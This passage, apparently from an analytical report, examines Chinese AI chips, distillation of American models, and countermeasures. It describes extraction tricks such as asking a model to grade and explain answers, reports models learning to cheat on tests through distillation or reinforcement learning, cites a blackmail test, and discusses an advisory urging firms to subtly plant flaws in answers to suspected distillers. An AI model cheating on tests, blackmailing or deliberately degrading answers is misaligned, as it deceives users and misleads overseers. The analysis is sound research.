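Chinese developers are meanwhile moving more of their training to Chinese chips, above all Huawei's Ascend.

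| Model | Developer | Chips | What they were used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | All training |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All training |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | Chinese chips | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek V5 | DeepSeek | Ascend | Training, reportedly planned |

The first three rows come from *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in China's state media, and the last comes from TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). LongCat-2.0 is large, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but none of the three finished models is a flagship from the five leading Chinese laboratories. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at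 inference (running a finished model) but struggling with training. Inference chips still help with training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a huge number of attempts.

Changing the chips does little by itself to change the model. The same weights give almost the same answers on Huawei's hardware as on Nvidia's. China Telecom and Huawei adjusted Xing4.1-Preview's architecture to suit Ascend chips, which are relatively weak at one type of calculation. According to Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, the model still sends each token to eight of 256 experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and is designed for agentic coding, a common purpose. Domestic chips would protect Chinese developers from an American embargo, but there is no evidence that they would give a model different dispositions.

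### Scarcity, invention and copying

Chip shortages affect independence mainly through how developers respond to them. Some redesign their models. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, rated M4 only 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. His team had responded with a form of attention that uses only about 0.2% of the data, and he said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size.

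Luong also argues that limited computing power pushes Chinese laboratories to experiment. Epoch AI is more doubtful, because testing new ideas itself takes a lot of computing power. It points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models.

A chip shortage also makes distillation more attractive. If training on Claude's answers cuts the computing a laboratory needs several-fold, as Epoch AI guesses, that saving matters more when chips are scarce. The Reuters review of Chinese documents found that organisations were using more sophisticated ways to learn from American models, partly to offset the chip controls.

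Z.ai had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November, but increasingly effective safeguards against distillation helped to delay it, according to one unnamed source in The Business Times. It released the redesigned GLM-5.4 that month. If the source is right, Z.ai was relying on the outputs of American models for its next flagship while also developing new methods of its own. Chip controls are therefore likely to increase independence only if American companies also make distillation difficult.

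### Closing off the teacher

American companies are trying to do that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about suspected distillers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. Distillers have responded with software that switches to another supplier when one blocks them.

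Hiding a model's reasoning withholds some of the most useful training text, but a user can recover part of it indirectly. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes asking a model to grade an answer and explain its method in full. Another laboratory can then train on the explanation, which shows how the model recognises errors and weighs different qualities. To limit this, a company could also return only the score, or offer its best model only to selected customers.

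If these measures work, Chinese labs may learn more from one another, which would make their models more alike and less like Claude and GPT. Alibaba's QwQ-32B already appears to have learned from DeepSeek-R1.

### Altered answers

The September advisory also recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied text is less useful. It doesn't explain how. A company might put an error in a long proof, for example, or return code that works but is badly designed.

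The agencies say that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A laboratory that notices the changes may discard the text and stop collecting more, which would cut the link between the models. If it doesn't notice, its model may learn the flaws. Testing programs before training on them will remove broken code, but not code that passes the tests and has a security hole. A few bad examples can be enough to teach a model a flaw, as they were for the Qwen model that learned to cheat from o4-mini.

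Claude wouldn't have the planted flaw, since it would give the altered answers only to suspected distillers. But if Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all trained on similar altered answers, their models could end up with the same flaw and miss it when checking each other's work. The flaw could also return to the United States in products built on Chinese weights, such as Cursor's Composer.

Some ordinary customers would get altered answers too. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and the detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of other customers. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 95 distillers and 999 ordinary customers, so over 90% of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary customers. Some of those customers would publish the flawed text or code on the web, where Chinese and Western developers could collect it.

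### Markets and law

In July, Lambert said that officials in Washington were considering ways to restrict the best Chinese open-weight models. He thought the most likely result was a "shadow ban", in which vague legal threats discourage American companies from using them. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the government not to cut off access. Separately, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which targets distillation, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April.

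A ban would stop American companies from inheriting Chinese weights, but it could also leave them with fewer lineages to choose from. The company in the earlier example divides its work equally among Claude, Composer 2, Cogito v2.1, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which gives it about 2.8 effective lineages. Under a ban it would lose Kimi and DeepSeek. If the makers of Composer and Cogito both switched to the same American base model, one third of the work would go to Claude and two thirds to models built on that base. The effective number would fall to 1 / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1.8. If they chose two different bases, it would rise to 3.

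China's filing rules already favour domestic base models for public services. Some provinces have offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for cloud companies' data centres, which Luong notes often run on Chinese chips. The government also subsidises access to existing models and is building large datasets for Chinese industry. TechNode reports that ByteDance has limited its employees' use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, even when they pay for the tools themselves.

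Open weights and published methods still cross the border. The November chip rule formally abolished a US export-control category for model weights, which the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce. In July, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. Even software that reduces dependence on Nvidia can become available to everyone. On 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its software for running models on Ascend chips (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

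### Would similar rewards make the models alike anyway?

Lambert argues that distillation matters less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. A laboratory can use Claude's outputs to give its model a start in a new area, but the model then improves through its own attempts. The technology writer Ben Thompson thinks reinforcement learning instead makes distillation more useful, because a strong model such as Claude can grade each step of those attempts.

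Lambert replies that a large training run involves perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts, and that Claude would be too slow and expensive to grade them all. A laboratory might be able to send Claude that many requests, since Anthropic says Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges with it in three months. But if the tasks were long and each of 30 million attempts contained 50,000 tokens, Claude would have to read 1.5 trillion tokens, 15 times what Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected. Lambert is probably right about long tasks, but a laboratory could still have Claude grade short answers or a sample of attempts.

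Less distillation of skills doesn't necessarily mean less inheritance of behaviour. Brand thinks that a model picks up its manners during fine-tuning on examples and most of its strongest abilities later, in reinforcement learning. A simple calculation shows how those early habits could survive. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Let *S*(*y*) be the starting probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) its reward and *β* the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, training produces the probabilities

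*P*(*y*) = *S*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes them add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the same relative probability. Suppose a coding test gives 1 for any program that passes and 0 for failure, and *β* is 0.25. Models A and B start with different habits.

| | Proper solution | Shortcut that passes | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before | 40% | 10% | 50% |
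| Model A, after | 78.6% | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| Model B, before | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Model B, after | 19.6% | 78.6% | 1.8% |

Training with the same reward has brought both models to a 98% pass rate, but B takes shortcuts four times as often as A.

Real training only approximates this, and some developers weaken or drop the penalty. If shortcuts are easier to find than proper solutions, both models may learn to use them, whatever their starting habits. Two Qwen models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without any examples from o4-mini. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were at opposite extremes in the blackmail test, even though Anthropic and Google have similar commercial aims and both sell coding agents. Similar rewards are most likely to produce similar faults in the tasks that developers score, and models can still differ widely elsewhere.

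### Three possible outcomes

| Outcome | Conditions | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate and different | Barriers to distillation hold, and Chinese developers have enough chips to create their own training examples | Chinese–Western pairs share fewer errors than equally accurate pairs of Western models |
| Late copying | Chips stay scarce, but resellers still supply Western outputs | Chinese models resemble older Claude or GPT versions, and several have the same unusual flaw |
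| Separate but alike | Distillation ends, but both sides reward the same things | Style and other fingerprints differ, but the models cheat or flatter in the same situations |

Prose style alone would be weak evidence of whether a model is independent, because a lab can rewrite borrowed text to hide its source. Shared errors and behavior on new tasks would be better evidence.

None of this will be clear for some time. A lab can keep using the answers it has already collected, and its new models often build on old ones. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training. If a lab generates training examples with its own earlier model, the new model may also pick up habits that the earlier one learned from Claude. Late copying therefore seems the most likely outcome for the next year, even if the barriers are now working.

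### Diversity and shared safeguards

Separation could improve safety if it made the models fail on different tasks. With a correlation of 0.38, the rough estimate for Chinese–Western pairs, two models that each fail on 5% of tasks fail together on 2.1%. If separation reduced the correlation to 0.2, they would fail together on 1.2%. But losing access to chips and good training examples could also make the Chinese model worse. If its failure rate rose to 12% and the correlation stayed at 0.2, the two would fail together on 2.0% of tasks, which would erase nearly all the benefit.

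A model with different restrictions can also be a useful fallback. According to Brand, Hugging Face tried to use GPT and Claude to analyse an attack on its systems, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used Z.ai's GLM instead. An American ban on Chinese models would remove that option for defenders in the United States, while attackers elsewhere could keep using them.

Separation could also stop good behaviour from spreading between models. Tang and Yen found that training other companies' models on a harm-avoiding model's ordinary correct answers made them more careful too. Chinese models may have picked up some of Claude's caution this way, although distillation often weakens refusals. Fudan University expects the restrictions to raise the cost of alignment late in training, at least in the short term.

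Mistrust could also keep models away from foreign safety testers, according to Chen and Li, who cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Their article appeared in Chinese state media, which has an interest in blaming Washington, but the problem is real. The British and American institutes could test Kimi K3's weights because Moonshot published them. If Chinese laboratories keep more of their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, outside testers will need the developers' permission.
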